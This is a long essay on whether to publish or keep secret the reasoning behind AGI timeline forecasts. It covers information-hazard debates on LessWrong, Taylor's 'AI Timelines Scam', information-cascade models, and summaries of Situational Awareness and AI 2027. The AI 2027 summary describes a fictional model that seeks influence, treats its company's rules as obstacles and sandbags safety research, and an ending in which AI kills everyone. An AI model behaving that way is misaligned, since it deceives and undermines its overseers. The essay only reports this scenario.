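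An organisation's plans can reveal its timeline in the same way. If an AI safety group cancels every project that would take more than three years, observers can guess roughly when it expects AGI. But they may think the group is far more confident than it is. The MIRI employee pointed out that a 5% chance of having Lyme disease justifies significant action, because treatment works much less well if you wait. Similarly, a group might put only a 20% chance on early arrival and still devote nearly all its effort to preparing for it.

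Outsiders learn more from silence when it is selective. Suppose Ana obtains 100 results in a year, five of which could speed up AI. She publishes all of them except those five and five others that she hasn't had time to write up. If a rival hears about one of her experiments and finds no paper on it, there is a 50% chance that the result could speed up AI. If Ana publishes nothing, that chance is only 5%. MIRI's policy of withholding most results by default had this advantage, although an organisation that announces such a policy also reveals that it hopes to find something worth hiding.

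People who worry about such inferences may be reluctant even to explain why they are being secretive. The MIRI employee imagined having five reasons for privacy but being able to share only three, so listeners would judge the case on those three and think they had heard all of it. Another participant, who had no connection with any AI safety organisation, said that a researcher who has correctly identified a dangerous subject may be unable to explain the danger without explaining the subject. If everyone distrusts people in her position, her reputation suffers because she was careful, and she may start avoiding research that she couldn't later justify keeping quiet about. That harm is real, but a researcher who is mistaken about the danger, or who enjoys having secrets, would behave the same way.

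### Stating a date and explaining the path

In 2021 readers of LessWrong discussed the advice that Taylor had reported. One of them asked whether anybody actually believed it. A reply separated "timelines are short" from "timelines are short because the path to AGI is such-and-such". Its author thought that publishing the bare statement on a forum like LessWrong was pretty harmless, and that explaining the path was especially risky under either of two conditions:

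1. The path is an obscure line of research.
2. The path is well known but not widely accepted, and the post adds new concrete evidence or good new arguments for it.

If neither condition held, the author saw no real problem. Ana's self-marking method meets the first condition. A 2020 post with new measurements showing that larger models keep improving would have met the second, because many companies doubted the scaling hypothesis at the time. A post repeating well-known arguments for the hypothesis would have met neither. The author also noticed that people who withhold the reasoning behind their timelines out of caution may become reluctant to mention the timelines at all.

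The author made an exception for famous AI researchers and politicians. If one of them published a prominent article saying that a focused project could build AGI today, it might contribute to a worldwide race, and the writer ought to consider that first. The article could have this effect without describing any methods, so the concern is Karnofsky's worry about attention on a larger scale. Leaving out the methods therefore protects against copying, but it doesn't stop people from hearing only that AGI is close and valuable.

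Someone in the 2019 discussion suggested that a forecaster could disclose more than a bare date by publishing her probabilities, saying how much of her view rests on technical reasons she won't share, and explaining the rest. For example, Ana might say that general trends alone would lead her to give AGI a 35% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and that an unpublished experiment raises her estimate to 50%. Readers can then examine her argument for 35% and see how much weight she gives the experiment, which nearly doubles the odds, from 35:65 to 50:50. But her rivals also learn that she has found something.

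### A break-even calculation

Whether Ana should publish depends on quantities that nobody has measured. The numbers below are invented and only show how the considerations fit together.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that Ana's method will keep working in much larger models. If it does, there is a 5% chance that her post causes a company to adopt it sooner and brings AGI forward by three months, or about 91 days. The chance of both is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%, so the post brings AGI forward by an expected 0.01 × 91 days, or about 0.9 days.

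To compare this with the benefits, suppose that 200 people work full time on making AI safe and that the harm from an earlier AGI is the work they no longer have time to do. If each loses 0.91 days, the total loss is 182 researcher-days. If the post stops seven researchers from each spending a month on a plan that Ana's finding would make useless, it saves about 210 researcher-days and is worth publishing. Stopping only two would save about 60, which is too few to justify publishing it.

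| Invented case | Chance of bringing AGI forward | By how much | Expected cost | Researcher-days the post must save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unknown blogger repeats familiar arguments | 0.01% | 1 week | 1 minute | 0.14 |
| Ana describes her method | 1% | 3 months | 0.9 days | 182 |
| A respected team publishes new evidence for a contested method | 10% | 6 months | 18 days | about 3,600 |
| The head of a leading laboratory prompts a national AGI programme | 20% | 1 year | 73 days | 14,600 |

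The calculation ignores that the lost days come at the end, when many more people may be working on safety. If there are 2,000 of them by then, Ana's post has to save ten times as much work. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so extra hours from many people today can't fully replace a lost month later. On the other hand, Ana may be wrong about her method. If it has only a 2% chance of working in larger models, the loss from publishing falls from 0.9 days to about two hours, and the criticism she would receive becomes more valuable. Participants in both LessWrong discussions argued that sharing an idea does less harm when the idea is less likely to be right.

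One advocate of near-total silence rejects this kind of weighing, arguing that an idea that helps capabilities research more than it helps alignment is bad to publish however small the effect, because the overall danger is the sum of many small contributions. But benefits add up in the same way. If a post shortens timelines by one minute, that is a reason for silence only if the post is worth less than a minute to the people working on safety. The advocate therefore has to claim that published AI research almost never helps them enough. But ignoring every effect on timelines because most are tiny would miss the cases in the last two rows.

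### The "overhang" post of 2020

LessWrong's moderators had to make a judgement of this kind in the summer of 2020. OpenAI had just released GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor. In *Are We in an AI Overhang?* (2020), Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, argued that much more was already possible. Jones defined an overhang as a period in which people could build transformative AI but don't, because nobody has realised they can. He predicted that GPT-3 would trigger projects a hundred times larger at companies like Google and Facebook, "with timelines measured in months".

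The post met the second condition fairly well. The scaling hypothesis was public but contested, and Jones added new estimates of what companies could afford. He had already published the post when the moderators considered promoting it to more readers. The moderator who promoted it wrote in the comments on *Are we in an AI overhang?* that they had been somewhat concerned that this might encourage AI companies to scale up drastically without regard for safety. After talking to other people, the moderator decided that the post added little risk.

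The moderator gave several reasons when asked why. Open discussion of an overhang would help people coordinate. The view was already fairly common among machine learning researchers, so hiding one good summary would barely reduce how many held it. Jones also stressed safety more than the next writer on the subject probably would. Promotion would mostly reach readers who cared about safety, and the post had already spread to large technology forums, so anyone it might tempt could already read it. This last reason justified promoting the post, but not publishing it in the first place.

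Another reader worried that a comment underneath was "essentially a persuasive essay for why other groups should compete with" OpenAI. Someone replied that technology executives hardly needed an essay to wonder why a competitor had something they lacked, and that OpenAI had given them much stronger evidence by releasing a product. A third person doubted that having the thought would change much, since carmakers had been able to see for fifteen years that the future was electric and had still been slow to switch.

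Nine months later, nobody had announced a project using anything close to a hundred times GPT-3's computation. Jones called his own post "pretty 'shrill'" and regretted not having made more concrete predictions. He still thought that far larger projects were affordable, but he had found it much harder than he'd expected to persuade people with the money to fund them, and was "not unhappy about this". His experience only weakly supports the moderator's judgement, because nobody can observe what Google would have done without the post. A later comment reported that both of Google's AI laboratories had moved enormously towards scaling since GPT-3 appeared. The commenter attributed this to how well scaling had worked, which people could see without having heard of Jones.

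### Replies to the case for restraint

The most common reply is that the ideas are already public. In the 2021 discussion, one participant accepted that caution might have made sense in 2017 but thought it was too late by then. If GPT-3 and everything OpenAI had published about it hadn't convinced an executive of scaling, the participant argued, another forum post wouldn't either. Another participant answered that most AI companies still didn't take scaling seriously, so many could yet be persuaded. The advocate of near-total silence compares a public idea to a ship that has 85% sailed and sees no reason to help it to 87%. These answers show that an idea can remain hazardous after publication, but one more post makes a difference only if the people who matter are still undecided. It is hard to believe that they are undecided about scaling in 2026.

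A rough description of the path to advanced AI can be both correct and useful to somebody for years. In 2020, according to a commenter on *Are we in an AI overhang?*, neither of Google's laboratories believed in the scaling hypothesis the way some of OpenAI's researchers did. The idea could be stated in a sentence and was very valuable, yet well-funded rivals had not acted on it. This example counts against the objection that anyone who knew the path precisely enough to give it away would be describing something competitors were about to find anyway, while anyone with a vaguer idea has little to reveal.

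But the same example suggests that correct guesses from outsiders usually get ignored. The commenter pointed out that in about 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that computers suitable for humanlike robots would appear in the 2020s. He and a few others had the dates more or less right, but the field regarded their theory as an extreme fringe view for most of that time. If companies ignored published arguments for two decades and then responded to a working model within a couple of years, the main hazard was the demonstration. This is a much stronger argument against secrecy about forum posts than against secrecy about results. It is also weaker where well-connected people are involved. One participant in 2021, who thought that talk of short timelines had influenced scaling research to some extent, had realised how many important people in AI read LessWrong. This participant still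 judged public discussion worthwhile on balance, but thought a reasonable person could disagree.

Restraint also slows the work it is meant to protect. Safety researchers who can't read each other's reasoning about timelines repeat the same arguments, and they are more likely to prepare for the wrong kind of AI. Private discussion can be franker, which offsets some of this. Bostrom cites a study of the US Federal Reserve in which officials voiced less dissent, and seemed to debate less well, after the bank began publishing detailed transcripts of their meetings. But most safety researchers don't take part in any given private discussion.

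One alignment researcher tries to limit the loss by waiting until others publish an idea before discussing it freely. The researcher expects somebody to publish any correct idea in the course of building AGI, after which discussing it gives nothing away. Until then, the researcher works on the idea alone, decides case by case what is safe to release, and never finds out whether those decisions were correct. Waiting does little harm if others publish within months, but if they take five years, every other safety researcher goes without the idea for that long.

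## The case against secrecy within the field

Secrecy also makes it hard for people in the field to judge the claim that AGI is near. Suppose a group tells a young researcher that AGI will probably arrive within twenty years and that she should drop her other plans, but says it can't give her its reasons. She can't check the reasoning for mistakes, and by the time she learns whether the forecast was right, she will have already chosen her career.

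The group's confidence is still some evidence, but its strength depends on how often groups without good reasons would say the same thing. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of groups with strong evidence would make this statement, and so would 40% of groups whose members had merely alarmed each other. Hearing the statement should then multiply her odds that the group has strong evidence by 60/40, or 1.5. If she began at a probability of 20%, she should move to about 27%.

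### Taylor's "The AI Timelines Scam"

Jessica Taylor, who had left MIRI two years earlier, made this objection at length in *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019). She describes an AI organisation, which she doesn't name, that makes three claims together:

1. AGI will probably arrive in the next twenty years.
2. Many of the organisation's reasons for believing this are secret.
3. They are secret because anyone who learned them could build AGI even sooner.

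When Taylor told a colleague about this, he answered, "Wow, that's a really good lie! A lie that can't be disproven." She thought he had immediately identified the most likely explanation. He overstated slightly, since the prediction will look bad if 2039 passes without AGI. But until then, those making the prediction can tell anyone who asks for their reasons that sharing them would be dangerous. One reader guessed that Taylor meant MIRI.

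Taylor explains why people might make such claims even if they were false. Optimistic leaders generally raise more money than cautious ones, and an AI project looks more valuable if AGI is achievable soon. She gives the example of the Human Brain Project, whose founder, Henry Markram, predicted in 2009 that a human brain would be simulated by 2019. The European Union funded the project with 1.3 billion euros, but the simulation didn't arrive. This shows that funders will pay for an overconfident forecast, but not that Markram would have raised less with a modest one.

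She also described conversations in which people said that "we" had to build AGI first because others wouldn't make it safe. They said "we" also had to discuss strategy privately so that others didn't get the wrong ideas. She saw little evidence for these claims and compared them to earlier scares about rivals, such as the American "missile gap".

Her last argument concerns how the field treats its critics. AI researchers shunned the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus after he attacked their methods in 1965. In 2018 Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had long criticised deep learning (the training of large neural networks behind most modern AI), pointed out on Twitter that a pioneer of the method now seemed to agree with him. Several researchers scolded him. As Taylor read the replies, the researchers mostly complained that everyone already knew about deep learning's weaknesses, or that Marcus should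 offer an alternative or use the field's own channels, rather than that he was wrong. If critics have to offer an alternative, she argued, every criticism comes with a new reason to think that AGI may be near.

Taylor accepts that deep learning is a major advance and that it may change the world within twenty years without becoming AGI. She doesn't rule out AGI in that time. She also allows that some researchers may have private evidence that it will arrive by then, though she thinks this unlikely. She claims that social pressures distort estimates, especially towards early dates. She mainly blames motivated reasoning, in which people believe what suits them without noticing, and doesn't think that most of the people involved are consciously lying. She thought the distortion was widespread because 73% of technology executives in one survey expected AGI within ten years.

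If few people are consciously lying, "scam" is a strange word for what they are doing. Scott Alexander, the blogger who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected to using it for "honest reporting of unconsciously biased reasoning". Taylor answered that she didn't know how far Bernie Madoff realised he was lying, but that he still ran a pyramid scheme. However, people know about Madoff's scheme because investigators found that the money was missing. Taylor had not seen the unnamed organisation's secret evidence, so she could not show that it didn't exist.

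### Which way the bias runs

Alexander agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic about timelines, but most of the people he knew who argued for early dates worked at nonprofits. He also thought Taylor could have written an equally compelling essay "proving" a bias towards late dates. Taylor disagreed. She accepted that people feel pressure to hold mainstream opinions, which then included fairly long timelines, but thought one could account for this alongside the other pressures. Another commenter pointed out that nonprofits and universities have even more incentive than businesses to call a new technology dangerous, because they sell advice about it.

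Other commenters offered support for the opposite argument, that researchers have incentives to say AGI is far away. People who remembered the AI "winters", when funding collapsed after researchers promised too much, feared another. Predicting a distant date also looked more scientific. One commenter listed four famous researchers who had said publicly that AGI was far away: Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Rodney Brooks. Another pointed out that researchers can get most of the benefits of hype by saying that AGI is remote but that practical uses of AI will be profound, which makes their work sound important without requiring anyone to worry about its dangers.

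These replies most weaken Taylor's argument about critics. LeCun had shown the attitude she described when he told Marcus to stop "criticizing it without proposing practical alternatives", though he then conceded that people may criticise without proposing alternatives. But he was also telling the public that truly intelligent machines were very far off. Taylor had quoted a reply to Marcus by Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist who was considerably more sceptical than Marcus that AGI would arrive soon. Lipton wrote that she had taken him slightly out of context, and she apologised and added a note to the essay. She could still argue that demanding alternatives favours early dates, whatever the people demanding them believe, but these researchers were clearly not protecting a belief that AGI was near.

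Comparing forecasts with results is a better guide to the direction of the overall bias than listing incentives, because nobody knows how strong each incentive is. In Todd's comparison, company leaders had slightly overestimated recent progress, as Taylor would expect, but the other groups had underestimated it. The pressures she described may therefore have been real in companies but weaker elsewhere than the pressure to sound cautious.

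### A debate that one side can't join

The MIRI employee who compared timeline reasoning to early work on nuclear weapons was replying to Taylor's essay, and another commenter gave a similar example about biology. Suppose Alice avoids discussing biological weapons in public because she fears terrorists will take an interest. You think she is exaggerating, so you publish an essay arguing that such weapons are too difficult to use. Alice knows a method that would prove you wrong, but she would rather let you mislead people than publish it and risk terrorists using it.

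If people who reject the technical arguments for early AGI publish and people who accept them keep quiet, open debate favours those who think there is no hazard. Readers will see mostly the case for a late date, and they can infer little from the lack of a published answer to a sceptic. The commenter saw this imbalance in Taylor's own essay, where she says she would have written something substantially different "or none at all" if she had found those arguments convincing.

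This objection explains how an honest group could behave as Taylor's unnamed organisation did. It doesn't help the young researcher, who would hear the same explanation from a group that was fooling itself. The commenter also recognised this difficulty, and thought people shouldn't let someone control a discussion by declaring subjects dangerous, or pretend that everything can be discussed without harm.

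Some people withhold their reasons even though they don't think sharing them would be dangerous. A reader drafting a newsletter summary of the essay agreed that incentives pushed estimates towards early dates. The reader then admitted to putting significant probability on short timelines and not explaining why, because the reasons were too complicated to convey in a few words. Listeners can't check such a view either, although a longer conversation would fix that.

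### The herd

Ben Pace was concerned more with how fear spreads than with funding. In his 2019 answer to Riceissa, he compared the field to a herd fleeing from a jaguar. Most of the animals never see the jaguar. They run because the others are running, which is often sensible, since an animal that stops to check may get eaten. But when people asked the herd's leaders why they thought a jaguar was coming, the leaders were very secretive.

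Pace had seen harmless versions of this on British railways. When a train is cancelled, only a few of the fifty people waiting can see the new platform on the board, but soon all fifty are walking to that platform. Sometimes he had been the first off a train at an unfamiliar station, guessed the way to the exit, and found everyone else confidently following him.

Pace suspected that a number of people worried about human extinction had adopted short timelines on trust, after watching their leaders become frightened. He cited Arnold, who had relied partly on someone closer to the research, and another acquaintance who took short timelines very seriously but had never worked out an explicit model. Pace thought this kind of trust was perfectly reasonable in one person, but he worried about what happens when many people rely on it while others advise against sharing the information needed to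 judge timelines independently.

Two examples can't show how common this was. The leaders had also explained more than the comparison suggests. Participants in Riceissa's thread quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2016 that he seemed to be planning for 8 to 40 years. Pace himself credited Yudkowsky with trying harder than almost anyone to explain how he thought about timelines. At least one prominent short timeline, Shane Legg's, also predated the fear of 2017.

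### How a cascade goes wrong

Economists call what Pace described an information cascade, which begins when people do best to copy earlier choices regardless of their own evidence. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) set out the standard model in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), mentions a case in which patients waiting for a transplant refused good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them.

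Suppose AGI is either near or far, and both are equally likely at the start. Researchers decide in turn which to believe. Each has one private piece of evidence, which points to the truth 70% of the time. They can see what earlier researchers decided, but not the evidence behind those decisions. Anyone who finds the two possibilities equally likely tosses a coin. Suppose AGI is in fact far.

- Dina goes first and follows her own evidence, so there is a 30% chance that she wrongly says "near".
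- Emil sees her choice. If she said "near" and his evidence agrees (30%), so does he. If his evidence points to "far" (70%), it cancels hers and he tosses a coin. He therefore repeats her mistake with probability 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65.
- The chance that both are wrong is 0.30 × 0.65 = 0.195. By the same reasoning, the chance that both are right is 0.70 × 0.85 = 0.595.
- Farah goes third. If Dina and Emil both said "near", their choices alone make "near" 75% likely. Evidence of her own that points to "far" lowers this only to 57%, so she says "near" anyway. Her choice reveals nothing about her evidence, and everyone after her faces the same decision.
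- If Dina and Emil disagreed, which happens 21% of the time, their choices cancel and Farah is in the position Dina was in.

The group therefore settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25%. A hundred people may agree by then, but only the evidence of the first two or so has influenced the answer. If eleven people showed each other their evidence and went with the majority, they would be wrong only when at least six pieces were misleading, which happens about 8% of the time.

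| How people decide | Chance of the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| One person alone | 30% |
| A sequence of people who see only choices, and toss a coin when balanced | 25% |
| The same sequence, but people follow their own evidence when balanced | 16% |
| Eleven people pool their evidence and take the majority | 8% |

Everyone in the model is honest, wants only to be right and makes the best choice available, so the herd argument could be correct even if Taylor was wrong about incentives.

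Bikhchandani and colleagues also stress that cascades are fragile, because a little new public information can overturn them. Suppose someone in the "near" group publishes one piece of evidence for "far". The shared probability of "near" falls from 75% to 57%. The next person whose own evidence points to "far" will put it at 36% and say "far".

### How well the model fits

People around MIRI could see colleagues change their careers or hear them say how frightened they were, but often couldn't learn what evidence had prompted this.

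The model also assumes that each person's evidence is independent, but many of these people had read the same papers and watched the same demonstrations. If eleven researchers are all alarmed by AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, pooling their evidence won't reduce the error to 8%, because their evidence is almost all the same. In that case secrecy does less damage than the table suggests, though people may also overestimate how much their agreement proves.

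Some people also have better evidence than others. Someone inside a leading laboratory might have evidence that is right 90% of the time, and people who copied her would do nearly as well as if they had pooled the evidence of eleven outsiders. Copying her is a mistake only if her evidence is much worse than people think, which is hard to judge while she keeps it secret.

The model's fixed queue is also unrealistic. Researchers talk to each other repeatedly and change their minds, and new AI systems continually provide public evidence that the model leaves out. This should have weakened any cascade that began in 2017. By 2026, a researcher who wanted to know whether AI was advancing quickly could use the products and look at years of test results.

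Finally, the people in the model can only say "near" or "far", whereas a real timeline is a distribution. Exact probabilities would prevent the cascade. If Dina's evidence points to "near", she says 70%. Emil then says 84% if his evidence agrees with hers and 50% if it doesn't, so Farah can work out what both of them saw. Publishing only a probability reveals no technical secrets, yet in the model it does as much good as publishing the evidence. With real people it would do less, because their numbers already include an unknown amount of deference to friends. It would help if they also published the numbers they held before talking to anyone.

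### What secrecy costs the people who keep it

Pace and Taylor were mainly concerned with people outside the secret. In another LessWrong discussion, a participant who had spent much of a career around attempts at secrecy argued that it also hurts the people inside. In this participant's view, secrecy can only slow the spread of information. Once a secret reaches someone in a large institution that wants it, the whole institution may learn it quickly. Meanwhile, safety researchers keep hearing fragments through rumour and negotiating over what they may tell each other. They lose more from this than larger institutions do, because their main advantage is that they can change direction quickly.

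The participant added that a group that keeps its views secret loses influence over people who might otherwise heed its warnings, because nobody changes plans without a clear and detailed explanation. The group can't solve this by telling only those who need to know, since it often doesn't know who they are.

Somebody offered Apple as an example of a company that keeps secrets without slowing itself down. The participant answered that Apple is one company with clear boundaries, and that its secrets last two or three years at most. A Google employee who stole one would have trouble using it without getting caught, but an institution that obtained a decisive AI secret wouldn't be afraid to use it. This argument is most convincing when applied to governments with spies. The person who raised Apple pointed out that many able researchers don't work for a government. Those researchers can't use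 results that nobody has shared with them.

Even agreeing on what to keep secret takes time. One LessWrong writer had begun to open many conversations with 5 to 25 minutes of discussion about what each person could repeat afterwards. The writer had also watched a researcher sit down with a friend to discuss secrecy and realise after ten minutes that secrecy prevented the researcher from giving any reasons. The writer still thought people were often right to keep information private.

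### A trusted arbiter

Commenters on Taylor's essay considered two ways of making secret reasoning easier to judge. One was to have a trusted arbiter examine the reasoning and report whether it was any good. One commenter doubted that everyone would trust the same person, but thought that two people who distrust each other can often find a third whom they both trust.

Another commenter objected that people often trust an arbiter like Carol for private reasons, such as having talked to her and found her sensible. Someone who hasn't talked to her would have to take her word as well as the group's. An arbiter also has to understand the subject well enough to find mistakes, and most people who do already work in the field, often with the same friends and funders as the group they would be judging.

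In the cascade model, an arbiter who examines eleven independent pieces of evidence can reach the 8% error rate. But if Carol hears only one leader's reasons and finds them persuasive, she may add little to what the leader has already said, and listeners who treat her verdict as a second piece of evidence will be too confident. METR could form its own opinion at Anthropic in 2026 because it saw internal data, but the public still had to trust its judgement. An arbiter who says that the secret reasons are good also tells rivals that there is something to look for.

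### Publishing the share that is secret

The other proposal was partial disclosure, as when Ana says how much her secret experiment raised her estimate. The commenter who suggested it thought that saying which kinds of reasoning had persuaded you would do very little harm.

However, a forecaster may not know the share. If Ana has thought about her experiment every day for a year, she can't easily say what she would believe without it. Readers also can't tell whether two people's secret evidence is the same. Suppose five researchers each say that public evidence would put them at 35% for AGI by 2030 and that an unpublished experiment raises them to 50%. If these are five independent experiments, a reader who combines them should reach about 92%, but if all five researchers heard about the same experiment, the reader should stop at 50%.

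The five could settle this by saying where their evidence came from, but that may expose a colleague or tell a rival which laboratory to watch. Even a rough statement would help. One of them could say "Most of my shift comes from trusting one other person" without revealing anything about how to build AGI, and readers would know not to count that person's view twice. Arnold had said something close to this about himself, which is how Pace noticed the problem.

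### The essay after AI's advance

In 2019 one commenter on Taylor's essay, who worked on practical uses of deep learning, expected public enthusiasm for AI to turn into hostility and research funding to fall. Six years later the commenter admitted to having been "way too bearish" about AI's practical impact. Those who promoted AI in 2019, whatever their incentives, had been right that people drastically underrated it. Five years after the essay, another reader wrote that the people Taylor considered deluded looked very accurate.

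Taylor agreed that they had been right about the direction and that she had underestimated AI progress, but she did not accept that this made their exaggerations correct. She also said that around 2017 she had been bothered by a more specific belief than rapid progress. When people around her talked about AGI within twenty years, they meant AI that would soon afterwards improve itself explosively, far beyond human ability. She thought that they had not justified this belief adequately and that some had suppressed discussion of it for fear of shortening timelines. She still predicted that no such explosion would happen by 2037.

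Her essay was weak as a forecast. She wrote about incentives rather than the technical arguments, on which she thought she had little to add to Marcus. People's motive to exaggerate is a reason to trust them less, but it is very weak evidence of how fast AI will advance.

Her complaint about secret reasons holds up better. AI's later progress shows that some people who expected early AGI were right about the direction, but not that their secret reasons were good. One group may have expected AGI by 2039 because it understood how well larger models would work, while another expected it because of a technique that failed a year later. Both forecasts look fairly good in 2026, but only the first group deserves extra trust for its next forecast. Outsiders can't tell the groups apart unless they publish their 2019 reasoning, which would give away very little by now.

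## The case for public warning, and the charge that it feeds the hype

People who warn the public that AGI is near usually accept that somebody may misuse the warning, but they think silence would be worse.

### What a public warning can do

Governments need years to prepare for a new technology. Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator would need four years and $400 million to write rules for AI companies and train people to enforce them. If AGI arrived before this work was done, the country would suffer $10 billion of damage that the rules could have prevented. With a 10% chance of AGI within four years, preparing prevents an expected $1 billion of damage, so the regulator should start now, even though AGI will probably take longer. With a 3% chance, preparing prevents an expected $300 million, which is less than it costs. The regulator therefore needs to know whether well-informed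 people would put the chance nearer to 3% or to 10%.

Many of those people work for AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of *AI 2027*, told the AI journalist Jasmine Sun in *forecasts vs. fiction* (2025) that a great many employees expected something more or less like his scenario. He called this an open secret and said they were too busy making it happen to write about it. They can act on this expectation when choosing which shares to hold or which laws to oppose, while everyone else plans for an ordinary decade. Sun added that policy and news coverage depend heavily on who is willing to explain things in public.

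Kokotajlo also wanted people to write their forecasts down so that others could hold them to account. After publishing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues invited sceptics to bet against them. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that by the end of 2028 AI would not match the best human programmers at AI companies while working faster and more cheaply. Jan Kulveit accepted worse odds, agreeing to pay $800 if the scenario proved as accurate as a post Kokotajlo had written in 2021 about the years to 2026, and to win $100 if it didn't. That bet makes sense only for someone at least 89% sure of winning (800/900). The team joked in their announcement that they were giving Kulveit the money, so at least one of them may have agreed with him.

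Publishing *AI 2027* also exposed a flaw in its forecast. More than a hundred people had commented on a draft, but a reader named Peter Johnson criticised one of the models behind its dates after it came out. Johnson complained that even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI within a few years under this model, which allowed AI progress to speed up so sharply that the starting point hardly mattered.

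Suppose, for example, that AI can now do tasks that take a person 15 minutes, and that the next doubling of this length takes six months, but each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. AI then reaches month-long tasks in about 3.1 years. If it could now do only one-second tasks, which are 900 times shorter, it would still get there in about 4.3 years, a delay of 1.2 years. If every doubling took six months, the delay would be 4.9 years. Kokotajlo and colleagues admitted that this part of their model was quick and dirty. They still thought progress might be accelerating, and said they had relied more on a second method, which the problem affected much less.

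Other readers answered with their own forecasts, as the authors had hoped. Lunt writes in *My AI Predictions for 2027* that he thought the scenario was way off and had imagined gloating about it at Christmas 2027, but realised the gloating wouldn't count unless he had published his own predictions first.

### "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays predicting that such systems would exist by the end of the decade. Aschenbrenner (2024) called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", mainly because of two trends. The computation used to train the best models was growing roughly threefold a year, and better algorithms were multiplying the gain by about the same factor. Together they gave about a tenfold improvement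 each year, or 10,000-fold in four years. He expected further gains from turning chatbots into agents that could work independently.

He compared OpenAI's GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, four years later, to a smart high-school student, so he expected another jump of that size by 2027. After that, he thought, hundreds of millions of AGIs could do AI research and fit a decade of progress into a year or less.

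Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to reach AGI before China. In his closing chapter, *Parting Thoughts*, he argued that liberty would not survive if Xi Jinping got it first, so he rejected simply pausing. He wanted the government to rapidly expand electricity production so that companies could build their data centres at home, and to keep the most important infrastructure under American control. He thought no start-up could handle superintelligence and predicted a government AGI project would begin in 2027 or 2028. He considered the danger from AI itself real but manageable.

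He also regarded an American lead as a safety measure. *The Free World Must Prevail* argued that if the United States and China were nearly even, each would abandon caution for fear that the other would reach superintelligence first, while a comfortable lead would leave room for mistakes.

Aschenbrenner publicly announced a date and explained his general reasoning, but he wanted AI companies to guard their methods far more closely. In the grid of Ana's options, he would publish the first two rows and keep the third secret. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his prediction that, without better security, key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months.

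Chinese officials can also read his public essay, in which he wrote that AGI would bring a decisive military advantage and that America wasn't protecting it. He also wrote that China would have a clear path to being competitive once its leaders "woke up" to AGI, at least while American security remained poor. They might have reached the same conclusion without him, but his argument implies that delay on their side was valuable.

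He wrote that perhaps a few hundred people understood what was coming, and he hoped some readers would feel its weight and take it as a "solemn call to duty". He admitted that he had almost certainly got important parts wrong and described the series as the most likely of many scenarios.

### "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo and colleagues tell a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, which uses each of its AI models to help build the next. They express this help as a multiplier on how fast the company improves its algorithms.

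| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's model | Multiplier | Time needed for a year of human-only progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | 8 months |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | 4 months |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | 5 weeks |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | 1 week |

China brings its AI companies together and steals Agent-2, but lacks the computing power to overtake OpenBrain. In September its leading company, DeepCent, is two months behind.

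By then, OpenBrain has trained Agent-4 by rewarding it for succeeding at difficult tasks and for appearing honest wherever anyone could check. As a result, its goals are to continue its research and gain influence, and it treats the company's rules only as obstacles. Researchers find that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some safety work, as though the model had been using its intelligence to do that work badly. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, but managers point out that the evidence is circumstantial and that DeepCent is close behind.

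The story splits when a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to carry on. In the "race" ending they do, and AI eventually kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending humans stay in control and later settle the solar system. The authors wrote the race ending first because they thought it most plausible, then looked for the most likely way the same situation could end better.

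*AI 2027* also describes what happens when nobody warns the public. OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself for months, so most politicians, academics and journalists underestimate them. Britain's AI Security Institute has an agreement to see new models before deployment, but OpenBrain interprets "deployment" as release to customers, so it shows the Institute nothing. The public first hears of Agent-4 when somebody leaks a memo to the *New York Times*. *AI 2027* defends its prediction that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in 2027, even though AI would by then be able to hack by itself. The figure reaches 20% after the leak.

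Kokotajlo and colleagues made no requests of governments in the scenario. They said they were aiming for accuracy and hoped to start a broad conversation. They offered thousands of dollars in prizes for rival scenarios and received about fifteen entries, most of which Kokotajlo thought were poor. They agreed that slowing down was the better choice at the point where the scenario splits into two endings, but said they did not endorse many other decisions in both endings. They promised policy recommendations later.

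*AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner agree on much, including the approximate date, the importance of automating AI research and the threat of Chinese theft. They disagree about the value of a lead, which Aschenbrenner thinks gives America time to be careful. In *AI 2027*, America has a two-month lead and about 70% of the world's AI computing power, against China's 10%, but company managers and officials still feel they can't risk stopping. Aschenbrenner's plan therefore depends on leaders being willing to give up part of their lead when a safety team asks them to. A larger lead would make that easier, but neither work establishes how large it would have to be.

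### Warnings from the companies

By 2026, people running AI companies were also calling for restraint. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for a slowdown. His warning is more credible than one from an investor who would profit from excitement about AI, because he knows much more about the latest models than most outside forecasters do and slowing down could cost his company a great deal of money.

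Even so, a company can have selfish reasons for wanting everybody to slow down. While still at OpenAI, Kokotajlo wrote an unpublished scenario in which the firms a few months behind the leader suddenly start supporting safety rules because the rules would hold the leader back. Similarly, in *AI 2027*, trailing companies lobby for regulation but act too late. A leading company might also welcome a slowdown that preserved its lead. Outsiders can learn more from whether a company accepts limits that apply only to itself than from whether it supports a general slowdown.

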